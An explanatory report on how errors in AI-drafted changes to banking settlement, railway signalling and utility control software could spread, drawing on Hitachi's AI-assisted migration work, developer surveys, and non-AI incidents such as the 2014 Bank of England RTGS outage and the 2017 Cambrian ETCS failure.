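# AI-written changes to railway, banking and utility control systems: how errors spread and what assurance they need

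## The systems concerned and how AI-written changes reach them

Railways, banks, and electricity and water companies run on software that their engineers change constantly. The engineers correct faults, add a station or a new type of payment, raise an alarm limit, fix a security flaw, or move an old program to a newer computer. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code from a written request, now draft some of these changes. An AI-written change is a change to code, configuration or data that a language model drafted wholly or partly, whoever approves it. An error in such a change could stop payments between banks, let two trains onto the same stretch of track, or show control-room staff false information about their network.

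### Three ordinary operations

Suppose a customer of one bank pays 500 euros to a customer of another. The payer's bank checks the balance, debits the account and sends a message to a settlement system, often one run by the central bank, where both banks hold accounts. The settlement system checks that the sending bank has enough money and moves 500 euros to the receiving bank's account. This step is settlement, the final transfer of money or securities that discharges an obligation between institutions. The receiving bank then credits its customer. Many systems for small payments add up what the banks owe one another and settle only the net amounts at fixed times.

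A train needs permission before it enters the next section of line. A signaller, or a program that sets routes automatically, requests a route. The interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting routes, checks that the track is clear, the points are locked in the right position and no other route crosses the requested one. Many European lines use the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends trains their speed limits and permission to proceed. Where ETCS works by radio, a trackside computer turns the locked route into a message that tells the train how far it may go. The onboard computer uses this message, the speed limits and the train's braking ability to calculate how fast the train may run at each location, and it applies the brakes if the driver exceeds that speed.

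To take a power line out of service for maintenance, a control room operator selects the line's circuit breaker in the energy management system, the software used to monitor and control the grid, and confirms the command to open it. The command travels over a communication link to a controller in the substation, which opens the breaker. A sensor sends back the new position, and the operator's screen shows the breaker as open. Water companies control their pumps and valves in much the same way. The on-site controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches pumps, valves and breakers.

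Engineers can alter any of these operations by changing configuration or data instead of program code. A bank's configuration includes how long its computers wait for a reply before resending a message, and its data include the codes that identify other banks. A signalling supplier may sell one interlocking program to many railways and prepare a separate set of data for each station, listing its points, signals and permitted routes. A grid's data describe which lines connect to which substations. A wrong entry in a route table can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, and a language model can draft either. An organisation that tracks only AI-written code will therefore miss AI-written changes to its configuration and data.

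### Safety-critical and mission-critical systems

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, and mission-critical if its failure stops an essential service without necessarily endangering life. A railway interlocking is safety-critical. Most banking systems are mission-critical, because when they fail, wages arrive late and shops cannot take cards, but nobody is hurt directly. Utilities have both kinds, sometimes in one control room. A grid operator can often keep supplying power for a while without some of its software, but a breaker that closes while people are working on the line can kill them.

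The two kinds of system also differ in how they can respond safely to a fault. An interlocking that detects a fault can hold its signals at red and stop the trains, although this causes delays. A payment system has no equivalent safe response, because stopping is the harm its owners want to avoid.

Engineers state the reliability a safety-critical function needs as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often the function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the following limits for functions that operate continuously or often. European railway standards use the same four bands.

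| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

The limit applies only to dangerous failures, so it does not cover an interlocking that wrongly holds a signal at red. If each function is at the limit of one dangerous failure in 11,400 years, a railway with 1,000 such functions should expect one about every 11 years. For functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate.

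Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a circuit board will fail from records of earlier ones. They have no comparable record for software, because it does not wear out. A software defect is present from installation and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. The standards therefore set out methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software at each level. A supplier that claims SIL 4 for a program is mainly claiming that it followed a demanding process, and using a language model to draft part of the program changes that process.

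Banks have no equivalent grades. They and their supervisors use targets for availability and for how quickly a service must be restored after a failure.

### AI as author and AI as component

A language model that drafts a change produces ordinary program text or data, which engineers can read, test and reject before it goes live. The installed program then runs without the model. An AI system can also run inside the live system, for example by forecasting demand for water and adjusting the pumps. It then produces new outputs during operation, and nobody can inspect them all in advance.

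The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure and machinery, whether an AI system is high-risk depends mostly on whether it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An AI system already in service before the relevant date is subject to these duties only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

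This wording does not cover a model that only writes code. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predates the July amendment, treats an AI system as a safety component of a product if it is, or is meant to be, part of that product. A coding model used only in a supplier's office is not part of the interlocking, and a conventional program does not become an AI system because a model drafted it. Under the draft, AI that a supplier delivers as a software update may be high-risk if the other conditions hold, but an update is not high-risk just because AI wrote it.

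The AI Act's coverage is uneven even for AI components. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the infrastructure in Annex III as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which leaves out railways and payments. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Railway equipment is covered through Section B of Annex I, where only a few articles of the Act apply directly and the detailed requirements have to come through railway law. The European Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss from what counts as endangerment, so an AI component in a payment system whose failure only stopped transfers would not be a safety component on that ground.

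The AI Act therefore gives a railway or a bank little guidance on what checks an AI-written change needs. Their obligations are those that already apply to their software, whether a person or an AI writes it.

### Hitachi's route from COBOL to Java

Hitachi, a Japanese industrial group that builds financial, energy and railway systems, has one of the better-documented programmes. Its president, Toshiaki Tokunaga, says about 15,000 of its systems support mission-critical infrastructure in Japan. Many companies have old programs that few people still understand, because the engineers who wrote them have retired. Many of these programs are in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and their owners want to translate them into a newer language such as Java.

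Hitachi's *Digital, AI* (2026), a May review of the company's technology, describes how it uses generative AI to convert COBOL to Java. The AI reconstructs design documents from the COBOL source code, converts them into design documents for Java, and then generates the Java code. Hitachi splits development into small steps with a prompt for each, and its tools can produce source code in bulk overnight. The company says it goes through design documents because the resulting Java is easy to maintain, which earlier methods had struggled to achieve.

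The documents also give engineers something to review before any new code exists, but they may omit details of how the old program behaves. If the old program rounds a fee down in one rare case and the reconstructed document leaves this out, the Java code will match the document perfectly and still charge some customers a different amount. A reviewer who compares only the new code with the new document cannot notice the difference.

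Hitachi has published few results that bear on this. When Hitachi (2024) introduced its development framework for mission-critical systems, it reported that generative AI wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the application code appropriately. This figure came from sample tasks and assumed that people had already completed the detailed design, so it is of limited use for judging migrations in which the AI must first recover the design from old code. At the same time, Hitachi began a trial with JCB, a Japanese payment card company, to test whether generative AI could become part of JCB's standard application development process.

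Microsoft's customer story *Hitachi streamlines development work and embraces generative AI with GitHub Copilot* (2025) reports that about 200 Hitachi employees tried GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, over three to four months from October 2023. Of the users surveyed, 83 per cent said they finished tasks faster. Hitachi used the assistant mostly for coding and for unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, and reported an average productivity gain of 10 to 20 per cent on this work. Microsoft owns GitHub, and the figures do not measure how many defects reached live systems.

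The newest project is still largely a plan. In June Hitachi (2026) announced that its engineers and OpenAI's would use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to analyse the source code of mission-critical legacy systems. A coding agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a programming task in many steps. The companies want to cover the process from recovering high-level specifications to testing the migrated system, and they will start with financial institutions before moving to other industries. The announcement includes no error rates and no example of a system that has completed such a migration.

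Other Japanese projects focus more on security than migration. Hitachi will also use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to strengthen the security of software for energy and other infrastructure, according to Jiji Press' *Hitachi to Use Mythos for Infrastructure Software, Products* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* reports that SoftBank announced an AI patching service for operators of transport, power systems and airports.

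### Adoption among embedded developers

Survey evidence suggests that AI-written code has already reached industrial equipment. RunSafe Security (2025) surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Embedded software is built into a device, such as a PLC or a train's on-board computer. In the survey, 80.5 per cent of respondents said they currently use AI tools in development, and 83.5 per cent said they had deployed AI-generated code to production systems.

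Oddly, the second figure is higher than the first. Some respondents may have stopped using the tools or may install code that a supplier generated, but they may also have understood "AI-generated code" in different ways. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, an article on the same survey, reports that the 83 per cent includes deployment "in limited cases". The figure could therefore include both a developer who accepted one suggested function for a diagnostic screen and a team that generates most of its control logic. Respondents named testing and validation as the most common use, at 28 per cent, ahead of code generation at 19 per cent. Although 96 per cent were confident that their existing tools could find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, the survey did not compare that confidence with any count of missed vulnerabilities.

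RunSafe also sells products that protect embedded software against attack while it runs, and its survey found that most respondents consider this kind of protection highly important for AI-generated code. This commercial interest is less likely to have influenced the adoption figures than the opinions about remedies, but the company's release does not explain how it chose its respondents. A larger survey by another security vendor, Black Duck, likewise found that AI tools were widely used. *The State of Embedded Software Quality and Safety 2025* (2025) polled 785 developers and security professionals and found that 89 per cent of organisations were already using AI coding assistants. In 39 per cent, only certain developers had permission to use them.

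Neither figure shows how much of a given device's code came from a model, or whether that code performs a safety function. RunSafe Security lists energy infrastructure and industrial control systems among the places where AI-generated code now runs, so the best available evidence for electricity and water is that some developers say they have deployed it. The published evidence for banks is mainly trials, migration methods and plans. Computer Weekly also reports that some Japanese financial institutions have access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model, but its purpose is defence against attacks, which need not involve writing changes to payment systems.

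AI-written changes are least documented in railway signalling, and there is no good public evidence yet that one has gone live in an interlocking. RunSafe's release gives no figure for signalling, and Hitachi's Codex project begins in finance even though the company also supplies railways. Hitachi sells AI for railways and energy under the name HMAX, but describes it as a way to run operations more efficiently and cheaply rather than as a tool for drafting an interlocking's code or route data. Signalling suppliers may well use coding assistants internally, as other embedded developers do.

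## How an error spreads through payment and settlement systems

Hitachi and OpenAI plan to start their migration work with financial institutions, where a software error at one company usually affects others. Banks pay one another through a few shared systems, and each bank relies on incoming money to fund part of its outgoing payments. The Bank of England's settlement system failed for about nine hours in 2014, and Japan's Zengin network failed for two days in 2023. In both cases, planned work on the system exposed a mistake that testing had missed. Neither failure involved AI, but an AI-written change could fail in the same way.

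### Gross and net settlement

In real-time gross settlement, a central bank settles each payment separately and in full. The Bank of England's system, itself called RTGS, settles payments for CHAPS, the British scheme for large and urgent payments, including those for house purchases. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) puts average CHAPS traffic at 144,000 payments a day, worth £252 billion.

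Net settlement needs much less money than gross settlement. If one bank's customers send 100 to a second bank's customers, who send 90 back, the first bank pays only the difference of 10 at the next settlement time. Until then, the second bank is owed money that it may already have credited to its customers. Payment schemes therefore often cap how much a bank may owe. When RTGS failed in 2014, the British schemes for smaller payments, Bacs and Faster Payments, kept processing customers' transfers, but the banks could not settle the resulting debts. If the debts had reached the caps, the schemes might have needed help to continue.

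Some gross systems use part of the net method. In April 2013 the Bank of England added a queue for less urgent CHAPS payments. A program searches this queue for payments that largely cancel out and settles them at the same moment, while urgent payments still go through immediately. This reduced the money banks needed by 21 per cent on average, according to Deloitte, but it also made RTGS more complicated.

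### Finality and deadlines

Settlement finality means that a completed transfer is unconditional and irrevocable, even if the paying bank goes bankrupt later that day. A 1998 EU directive protects transfers in designated systems from reversal under insolvency law. Finality lets the receiving bank use the money at once. If the payer could cancel, every later payment that relied on the money would be in doubt.

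The same rule makes a wrong payment harder to undo than a missing one. When a payment goes missing, the payer's bank still has the money and can send it after engineers repair the fault, though the delay may cost interest or a late fee. When a program pays twice or pays the wrong account, the recipient may already have spent the money. The sender then has to ask the recipient for a new payment back, and may have to go to court if the recipient refuses.

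The 2024 analysis of system failures by Japan's Financial Services Agency (*金融機関のシステム障害に関する分析レポート*) covers about 1,900 failures that institutions reported in the year to March 2024. They include program errors that reviewers missed and that led to duplicate transfers or transactions with the wrong account. In a similar case in securities trading, Knight Capital, an American broker, nearly collapsed in 2012 because it could not cancel most of the trades its faulty software had made.

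A bank may also pay twice if it receives no reply to a payment instruction and sends it again, when the first one had in fact settled. Banks can prevent this by giving each instruction a unique reference, so that the receiving computer can recognise and ignore a repeat. A change that created a new reference for every attempt would remove this protection, yet it would pass any test in which the first reply arrived on time.

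The harm a delay does depends on which deadlines it misses. In 2014 RTGS normally opened at 06:00 and closed at 16:20. CLS, an international system that settles foreign exchange trades, had hourly deadlines between 07:00 and 11:00, and house purchases normally completed by 13:00. A two-hour delay to a house payment might therefore go unnoticed if it began at 09:00, but if it began at noon it might postpone the move until the next day. A bank still waiting for a payment at the end of the day may have to borrow overnight.

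### How a fault at one bank can stop the others

Suppose banks A, B and C each hold 20 in their accounts at the central bank. A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 100. Each debt consists of many small payments, so a bank can pay part of it.

On a normal day, the 60 that the banks hold between them is enough to pay the full 300 they owe. A pays 20 to B, B pays 40 to C, and C pays 60 to A. The money then goes round again. A pays 60 to B, B pays 60 to C, C pays A the remaining 40 it owes, and A pays B the remaining 20. Every debt is now paid, and each bank again holds 20.

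Now suppose that a faulty update leaves A able to receive payments but not to send them.

| Step | A holds | B holds | C holds | Debt still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| B pays 20 to C | 20 | 0 | 40 | 280 |
| C pays 40 to A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

All payments now stop, although the software at B and C works correctly. Both banks are solvent, since each is owed 20 more than it owes, but they cannot pay because all the money has collected at A.

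Net settlement would cancel the three debts without moving any money, but only if A's instructions reached the system. Likewise, the Bank of England's queue program cannot match a payment that A never submitted.

B and C could protect themselves by paying A less until A starts paying again. In this small ring, C has nobody else to pay, but in a larger system it could use its 40 to pay other banks. CHAPS members set such limits for each of the other banks. The limits contain a fault at one bank, but they also make a backlog slower to clear. When RTGS restarted in 2014, the Bank of England asked members to switch to higher limits. The company that ran CHAPS later complained that this created "significant counterparty risk for a short period". Deloitte found that the higher limits caused no problems in practice.

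### The Bank of England outage of 20 October 2014

On the evening of Friday 17 October 2014, Bank of England staff edited the list of CHAPS members in RTGS. One bank was transferring its membership to a subsidiary, so the staff added the subsidiary and deleted the parent. They had last deleted a member in 2008, before the Bank introduced the payment queue and a backup system called MIRS.

The Bank considered the edit routine. Its procedure for identifying significant changes gave most weight to size and cost, and this was a small, cheap change to configuration. But earlier that year, engineers had introduced a design defect when they altered the software to prepare for the deletion. Two more defects dated from the work on the queue and on MIRS. All three were escaped defects, meaning they had passed every check and reached the live system.

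In the weekend tests, every CHAPS bank sent £1 to the new member, the subsidiary, which sent £1 back. These payments succeeded, as did further £1 payments just before opening on Monday. Nobody tested a payment between two existing members or to the deleted bank. At 06:02 one existing member tried to pay another, and settlement failed.

More regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken existing functions, might have found the problem. The Bank did this testing by hand, and a full round took up to eight person-weeks, so staff ran only the tests they thought relevant to each change. They also had no full copy of the live system on which to rehearse the first day after a change. For larger changes, the small team that wrote the code often had to test it too.

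One of the defects then made urgent payments restart unexpectedly, and staff could no longer be sure which payments had settled. Within half an hour of the failure, the Bank asked members to stop sending payments, and then to send their remaining payments to CLS. Technicians had found the cause by about 07:30, but they still did not know whether the account balances were correct.

Checking the balances took 165 minutes instead of the expected 60 to 90, partly because staff had to write and test seven database queries that day. They then removed the remaining references to the deleted bank and restarted settlement in stages. By 15:15 all members could submit payments normally. Deloitte translates the Bank of England's target of 99.95 per cent availability into about seven minutes of downtime a month, so the outage equalled more than six years of permitted downtime.

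The delay affected house buyers most. In a Law Society survey of solicitors, 30 per cent of the 157 responses described purchases that did not complete until the next day or later. Deloitte estimated from this that about 700 sales might have been delayed overnight, but warned that the survey was not representative. Land Registry records suggest a similar number, with 1,589 sales settled that day, about 750 fewer than the Monday average of about 2,340. Some of this shortfall may have had other causes, since banks reported a fairly quiet day for the housing market.

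The Bank limited the damage by extending the settlement day to 20:00. By then RTGS had settled every submitted CHAPS payment, worth £289.3 billion. Banks had sent instructions for the most urgent currency payments by fax that morning. These payments still missed the normal deadlines in South Korea and Australia, but CLS incurred no financial penalties. By March 2015 the Bank had paid nine compensation claims totalling £4,056.89, which does not reflect most of the inconvenience to people who could not move house.

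The Bank never switched to MIRS. Starting it would have taken up to two and a half hours, it lacked the payment queue, and staff feared they could not return to RTGS before the weekend. Deloitte agreed with the decision to repair RTGS, although it thought an early switch could have reduced the harm to house buyers and businesses. The Bank of England (2015) accepted all of the review's recommendations, which included more thorough regression testing and more independent testers.

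### The Zengin failure of October 2023

Zengin carries transfers between customers of different Japanese banks. It connects 1,100 institutions and handles an average of 8.33 million transactions a day, worth about 14 trillion yen (Jiji Press, *Japan Zengin Interbank System to Postpone Revamp to May 2028*, 2024). It opened in 1973 and had its first large-scale failure in October 2023.

Over a three-day weekend that month, the operator replaced relay computers, which pass messages between banks and the central system. On the morning of Tuesday 10 October, some banks could not send or receive interbank transfers. Bloomberg's *MUFG, Japan Banks Disrupted by Glitches at Money Transfer System* reported 11 affected banks, including MUFG Bank, while Jiji Press' *全銀ネットに報告命令へ システム障害で* (2023) later reported 10.

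The Financial Services Agency traces the failure to an error in a table of bank names that the system needed to process transfers. This fault in reference data was enough to stop transfers at some of the country's largest banks. The agency's report refers only to a "fund-clearing institution", but the events it describes match those at Zengin.

The agency blames weak supervision for the failure to find the error before the system went live. The operator had given the work to a contractor and did not check thoroughly enough how the contractor reviewed it or what the tests covered. The operator also lacked a continuity plan for this project's risks and was poorly prepared for a large failure, which lengthened the recovery.

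The disruption lasted two full days. Hit 96.7's *Failure at Japan bank clearing system disrupts 1.4 million transfers*, a radio station's report based on the operator's figures, states that about 1 million of the first day's 1.4 million affected transfers went through by other means, while the remaining 400,000 were still waiting that evening. Normal service returned on Thursday morning, according to The Japan News' *2-Day Japan bank system failure resolved; 5 million bank transactions affected* (2023). The 5 million figure includes both outgoing and incoming transfers, so it may count some twice. At a press conference reported by the Financial Services Agency (2023), the finance minister said that people had not received money they needed to live on and that payments between businesses had been late.

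Substitute processing limited the harm, and so did most institutions' continued access to the network. Some customers made their payments from an account at an unaffected bank. According to Jiji Press' *システム障害の損害補償 手数料・遅延金など負担* (2023), the operator arranged for banks to reimburse the extra fees for doing so, late-payment charges and overdraft interest. The scheme also covered the fee for recalling a duplicate transfer, as some customers had evidently sent a delayed payment again and needed one of the two back.

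The operator has since postponed a larger renewal of Zengin by six months, to May 2028, and will run the old system in parallel for a time afterwards. Banks should then be able to return to the old system if the new one fails.

### Shared systems and the limits of recovery

The failures at RBS in 2012 and TSB in 2018 began inside individual British banks and mainly affected those banks' own customers. A fault in a settlement system affects many banks at once, and duplicate equipment may not help. RTGS ran on fault-tolerant computers at two sites and had been fully available for five years. A second site protects against a fire or a broken machine, but if both sites use the same defective program or data, both can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A long record of reliable service also offers little reassurance, because it predates the latest change. The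 Financial Services Agency likewise warned institutions not to rely too much on a system's past performance.

During an outage, operators have reason to restart quickly to meet payment deadlines. But settled payments are final, so restarting with wrong balances could create payments that nobody can reverse. In 2014 the Bank of England chose to delay its restart, and checking the accounts alone took more than two hours. Under international principles, systems of this kind should be able to resume within that time.

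Longer opening hours help if the repaired system can catch up and the recipients are still at work. In October 2014, RTGS could process a full day's CHAPS payments in under three hours, and it failed early enough to leave time for this. A failure in the late afternoon would have left much less time. Even so, the Bank recognised that some house payments would arrive too late for buyers to complete their purchases that day.

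Contingency payments allow the most urgent transfers to go ahead, but they can create duplicates. When RTGS restarted, CLS received 22 duplicate payments, though some may have been repeated instructions rather than money sent twice. CLS had to find out which manual payments banks had already made. A change of shift at the Bank made this harder. CLS told Deloitte that the incoming staff did not seem to know which payments those were.

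Extended hours and contingency payments deal with money that has not arrived. Banks depend on reconciliation, the comparison of separate records of the same payments, to find money that has gone to the wrong place. Reconciliation works best when different programs or organisations produced the records. If an AI-written change miscalculates a fee and the bank's ledger and customer statements both use the result, the two will match. The bank may then learn of the error only when a customer or another bank checks the payment against their own records.

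## How an error in railway control removes protection

Unlike a payment system, a railway usually has a safe response to a fault, because a stationary train is almost always safer than a moving one. Engineers therefore design signalling to be fail-safe, meaning a fault should stop or slow trains. This protection works when the system can detect the fault. An error that leaves plausible but wrong information in the system can remove the protection while trains keep running.

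### Stopping when in doubt

Many railways detect trains with a small electric current in the rails. The current holds a relay closed, and only a closed relay lets the signal show green. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a power cut also opens the relay, turning the signal red even though no train is there. Engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves trains with less protection than they need, for example when a signal shows green in front of an occupied track.

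Software can follow the same principle. If a signalling computer receives no message, or two messages that contradict each other, it can withhold permission to proceed. But it can do this only if it detects a problem. A speed limit of 160 km/h is a valid value, so a program may accept it even where the turnout ahead is safe only at 100 km/h.

### The path of ETCS data

Where ETCS works by radio, engineers record the line's layout, gradients and speed limits, and the positions of its balises. A balise is a transponder between the rails that a passing train uses to work out its location. The engineers load these data into a trackside computer called the radio block centre, and railway staff add temporary speed restrictions. The radio block centre combines this information with the routes that the interlocking reports as available, and sends each train a movement authority, which is permission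 to proceed as far as a given point. The onboard computer enforces the limits in that message.

Engineers have to prepare hundreds of kilometres of such data for each new line, under time and budget pressure, according to *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026). Lecomte and Germain work for CLEARSY, a French company that checks railway software and data. Automatic checks can catch some errors before the data reaches the train, but a wrong value can pass every check.

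| Step | Errors that checks can catch | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers prepare the track data | A missing or impossible value | A plausible limit that is too high |
| Staff enter a temporary restriction | A location that is not on the line | A restriction in the wrong place |
| The radio block centre builds the message | A conflict with another train's authority | A missing restriction |
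| Radio carries the message | Characters that change on the way | A wrong value that arrives intact |
| The train supervises its speed | A driver who exceeds the limit received | A received limit that is too high |

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives the example of a speed restriction that runs from 102 km 150 m to 102 km 800 m. The radio block centre measures from the nearest group of balises, at 102 km 500 m, so it stores a restriction that starts 350 metres before the group and ends 300 metres after it. If the table of balise positions wrongly placed the group at 102 km 400 m, the stored restriction would start only 250 metres before the group, and trains would slow down 100 metres too late. A program that checked the result by converting it back with the same table would not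 detect the error.

On conventional British lines, drivers would also see trackside signs warning of a temporary speed restriction and hear a cab alarm triggered by magnets between the rails. The Cambrian lines in Wales have no such signs because ETCS shows the permitted speed in the cab.

### The Cambrian line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines have used ETCS since 2011 as a pilot for the British network. In October 2017 they had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings, to give people enough time to see an approaching train. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a section of track that it had already released and that was now part of another train's movement authority. The radio block centre responded safely to the conflict by restarting, and the three trains on the lines waited.

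The restart erased the temporary restrictions because the radio block centre kept them in memory that does not survive a reset. A separate server should have sent them again, but part of its program had stopped running, probably because of a corrupted database entry. The server's alarms monitored only its connections to the radio block centre and the signallers' screen, which two other parts of the program maintained. The screen kept showing the restrictions as active, using information from before the restart.

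Before trains could move again, the signallers had to compare the speed restrictions on the screen with a printed list. The two matched, and service resumed, but four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. The first three drivers reported nothing, although they were supposed to know the restrictions from their weekly notices. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h and then reported a fault with his display. Nobody was hurt, but a person who first saw the train 200 metres away would have had 9 seconds to get clear, instead of the 24 seconds they would have had at 30 km/h.

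European specifications required SIL 4 for speed supervision, but the server that stored the restrictions met only SIL 2, and its designers relied on the signallers' comparison to make up the difference. This check could work only if the screen received its information by a different route from the one that reloaded the restrictions, but both depended on the part of the program that had stopped.

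Nobody had written the need for separate routes into the requirements. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), wrote the software requirements in France and developed the server software in Spain, where the team probably did not know about this need. The hazard analysis missed the shared weakness, and the test of the display did not cover a stopped program. A language model given the same requirements could have produced the same design, and tests based only on those requirements would have passed it.

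The independent safety assessor nearly found the problem. Much of the evidence for the server came from a French high-speed line still under development, and the assessor asked for proof that someone had fully assessed the French version. It accepted an earlier review by the French railway SNCF and closed the question. Before the French line opened, its engineers changed the radio block centre so that a restart no longer erased the restrictions, but nobody made this change on the Cambrian lines. RAIB concluded that a proper safety case for the server, a documented argument that it met its safety target, would probably have exposed the flaw.

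RAIB asked Hitachi's signalling business to review how it identifies and tests safety requirements, and to provide a SIL 4 solution that would restore the correct restrictions after a restart. It also asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to adopt a mandatory procedure for overseeing suppliers of such software. Hitachi had completed the review by December 2020, according to ORR (2020), the British rail regulator. Stewart (2024) told RAIB that the regulator had closed the recommendation for a technical solution in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

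### The Tsuen Wan line, March 2019

Hong Kong's rail operator, MTR, was testing a new signalling system when two trains collided near Central station at 02:44 on 18 March 2019. The line was closed to passengers for the night. Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that both drivers went to hospital and left the same day, and that service between Central and Admiralty stopped for two days.

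The government's investigator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traced the collision to the third of three computers that controlled that part of the line. According to EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), the second computer stayed fully synchronised with the first, while the third took over only if both failed. To keep a fault in the data from disabling all three, the designers copied only some data to the third computer. It had to rebuild the rest, including its record of conflict zones, places such as crossovers that only one train may occupy at a time.

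In June 2017 the contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, discovered that the program did not follow this design, according to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper. The contractor corrected the program in July but introduced a new error. After the third computer took over, the program skipped the routine that combined stored and live data about each conflict zone. The computer therefore had no record of the conflict zone at Central and allowed two trains onto the crossover at once.

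The night's drill simulated a failure of the first two computers during rush hour, with 34 trains. One train was leaving Central at 31 km/h when another, arriving at 19 km/h, ran into its side. The driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency button, but too late to prevent the collision.

Better documentation might have helped the contractor find the error. Its design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive but left out the conflict zones, so its engineers had no written requirement to check the new code against. They had also never fully simulated conflicting routes with the first two computers not working. After the crash, investigators reproduced the collision by running the same software in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, which is good evidence that such a simulation would have revealed the error beforehand.

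MTR had received general warnings about the software. Its independent safety assessor reported weaknesses in October 2018 and wrote in February 2019 that the likelihood of an unsafe event was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the start of passenger service but continued the drills. The assessor's task was to certify the system for passengers, not to judge whether it was ready for tests with trains. One of EMSD's consultants found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills. An independent software audit was also overdue, although EMSD's advisers thought it might have missed the error.

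EMSD called for a full risk assessment of the third computer and for as much simulation as possible before delivery. It also criticised MTR for leaving too much to the contractor. MTR promised to extend the assessor's work to tests with trains, simulate more situations and set up a safety committee for testing. MTR had suspended all tests of the new system immediately after the collision. The government said it would let train tests resume only after MTR had completed the remedial work and EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe.

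The July 2017 change was meant to make existing code match its design, which is an ordinary task for a coding assistant. A reviewer who compared the new code only with the incomplete documents could have missed the error, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### La Milesse, December 2019

On 22 December 2019, a French high-speed train ran through a turnout at La Milesse, on the line between Paris and Rennes, at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. A turnout leads a train onto another track along a curve. Sideways acceleration on a curve rises with the square of the speed, so the train's sideways acceleration was about 2.7 times what it would have been at the limit.

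ETCS was supervising the train, and the onboard computer should have applied the brakes if it had received the correct speed limit for the turnout. BEA-TT, the French investigator of land transport accidents, published its findings in *Rapport d’enquête technique sur la survitesse d’un TGV à La Milesse* (2021). Its investigation led to a recommendation about data validation, the check that track data are correct before trains rely on them. According to Lecomte and Germain, BEA-TT wanted the evaluation of that check to explicitly use verification, testing and formal-proof tools. The recommendation suggests that wrong data had passed the checks before the line opened.

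Wrong data can remove protection even when the software has no fault. If an AI-written change to a speed table raised the limit at one turnout from 100 to 160 km/h, every program could work as designed and still let a train go too fast. A test train would reveal the mistake only if it took that turnout and somebody compared the permitted speed with a correct source.

### Why a backup computer may not help

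Like the Bank of England's second site, a backup signalling computer offers little protection against a defect it shares with the main computer. Signalling systems also often perform each calculation on two processors and stop the trains if the results differ. This can detect a faulty chip, but two processors running the same program on the same wrong data will produce the same wrong result.

Copying data between computers also copies errors. The Cambrian server had a standby that updated its database from the main server every five seconds. In RAIB's reconstruction, the standby took over, read a corrupted entry in its own copy and stopped part of its program. The repair work supports this. When technicians emptied the standby's database, let it copy the main server's data again and restarted it, an error message appeared. Engineers later produced the same message in a laboratory by restarting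 a standby with a corrupted database.

The designers in Hong Kong avoided this risk by not copying all the data to the third computer. That computer then needed extra code to rebuild the missing data, and the error was in that code. The code mattered only after two other computers had failed, so years of normal service might never have revealed the error. Felix Schmid, a signalling professor who advised EMSD, thought the people involved had not clearly understood why the third computer worked differently from the second.

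Railways can reduce the risk by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. The programs may still share an omission if the teams work from the same incomplete requirements, and may share other mistakes if the same language model writes them all.

A separate source of information gives stronger protection. After the Cambrian incident, staff began checking the restrictions with a data logger that records the messages between the signalling computers. The logger does not depend on the program that had failed, so it can show that a restriction is missing even when the signallers' screen lists it as active. Local maintenance staff also began confirming daily that trains were receiving the restrictions.

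### The cost of stopping trains

Stopping trains protects them from collision, but frequent stops create other risks. The Cambrian radio block centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year, and software failures affected trains more than three times as often as the reliability target allowed. Most of these failures were harmless in themselves, because the computer did not send a movement authority and the train waited.

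In a city, the same kind of interruption affects far more people. In October 2018, the signalling on four Hong Kong lines stopped working shortly before the morning rush hour, the South China Morning Post reported. MTR later blamed a previously unknown incompatibility between computers from Siemens and Alstom. The Alstom computers could reset themselves, but staff had to reset the Siemens ones by hand, according to the newspaper.

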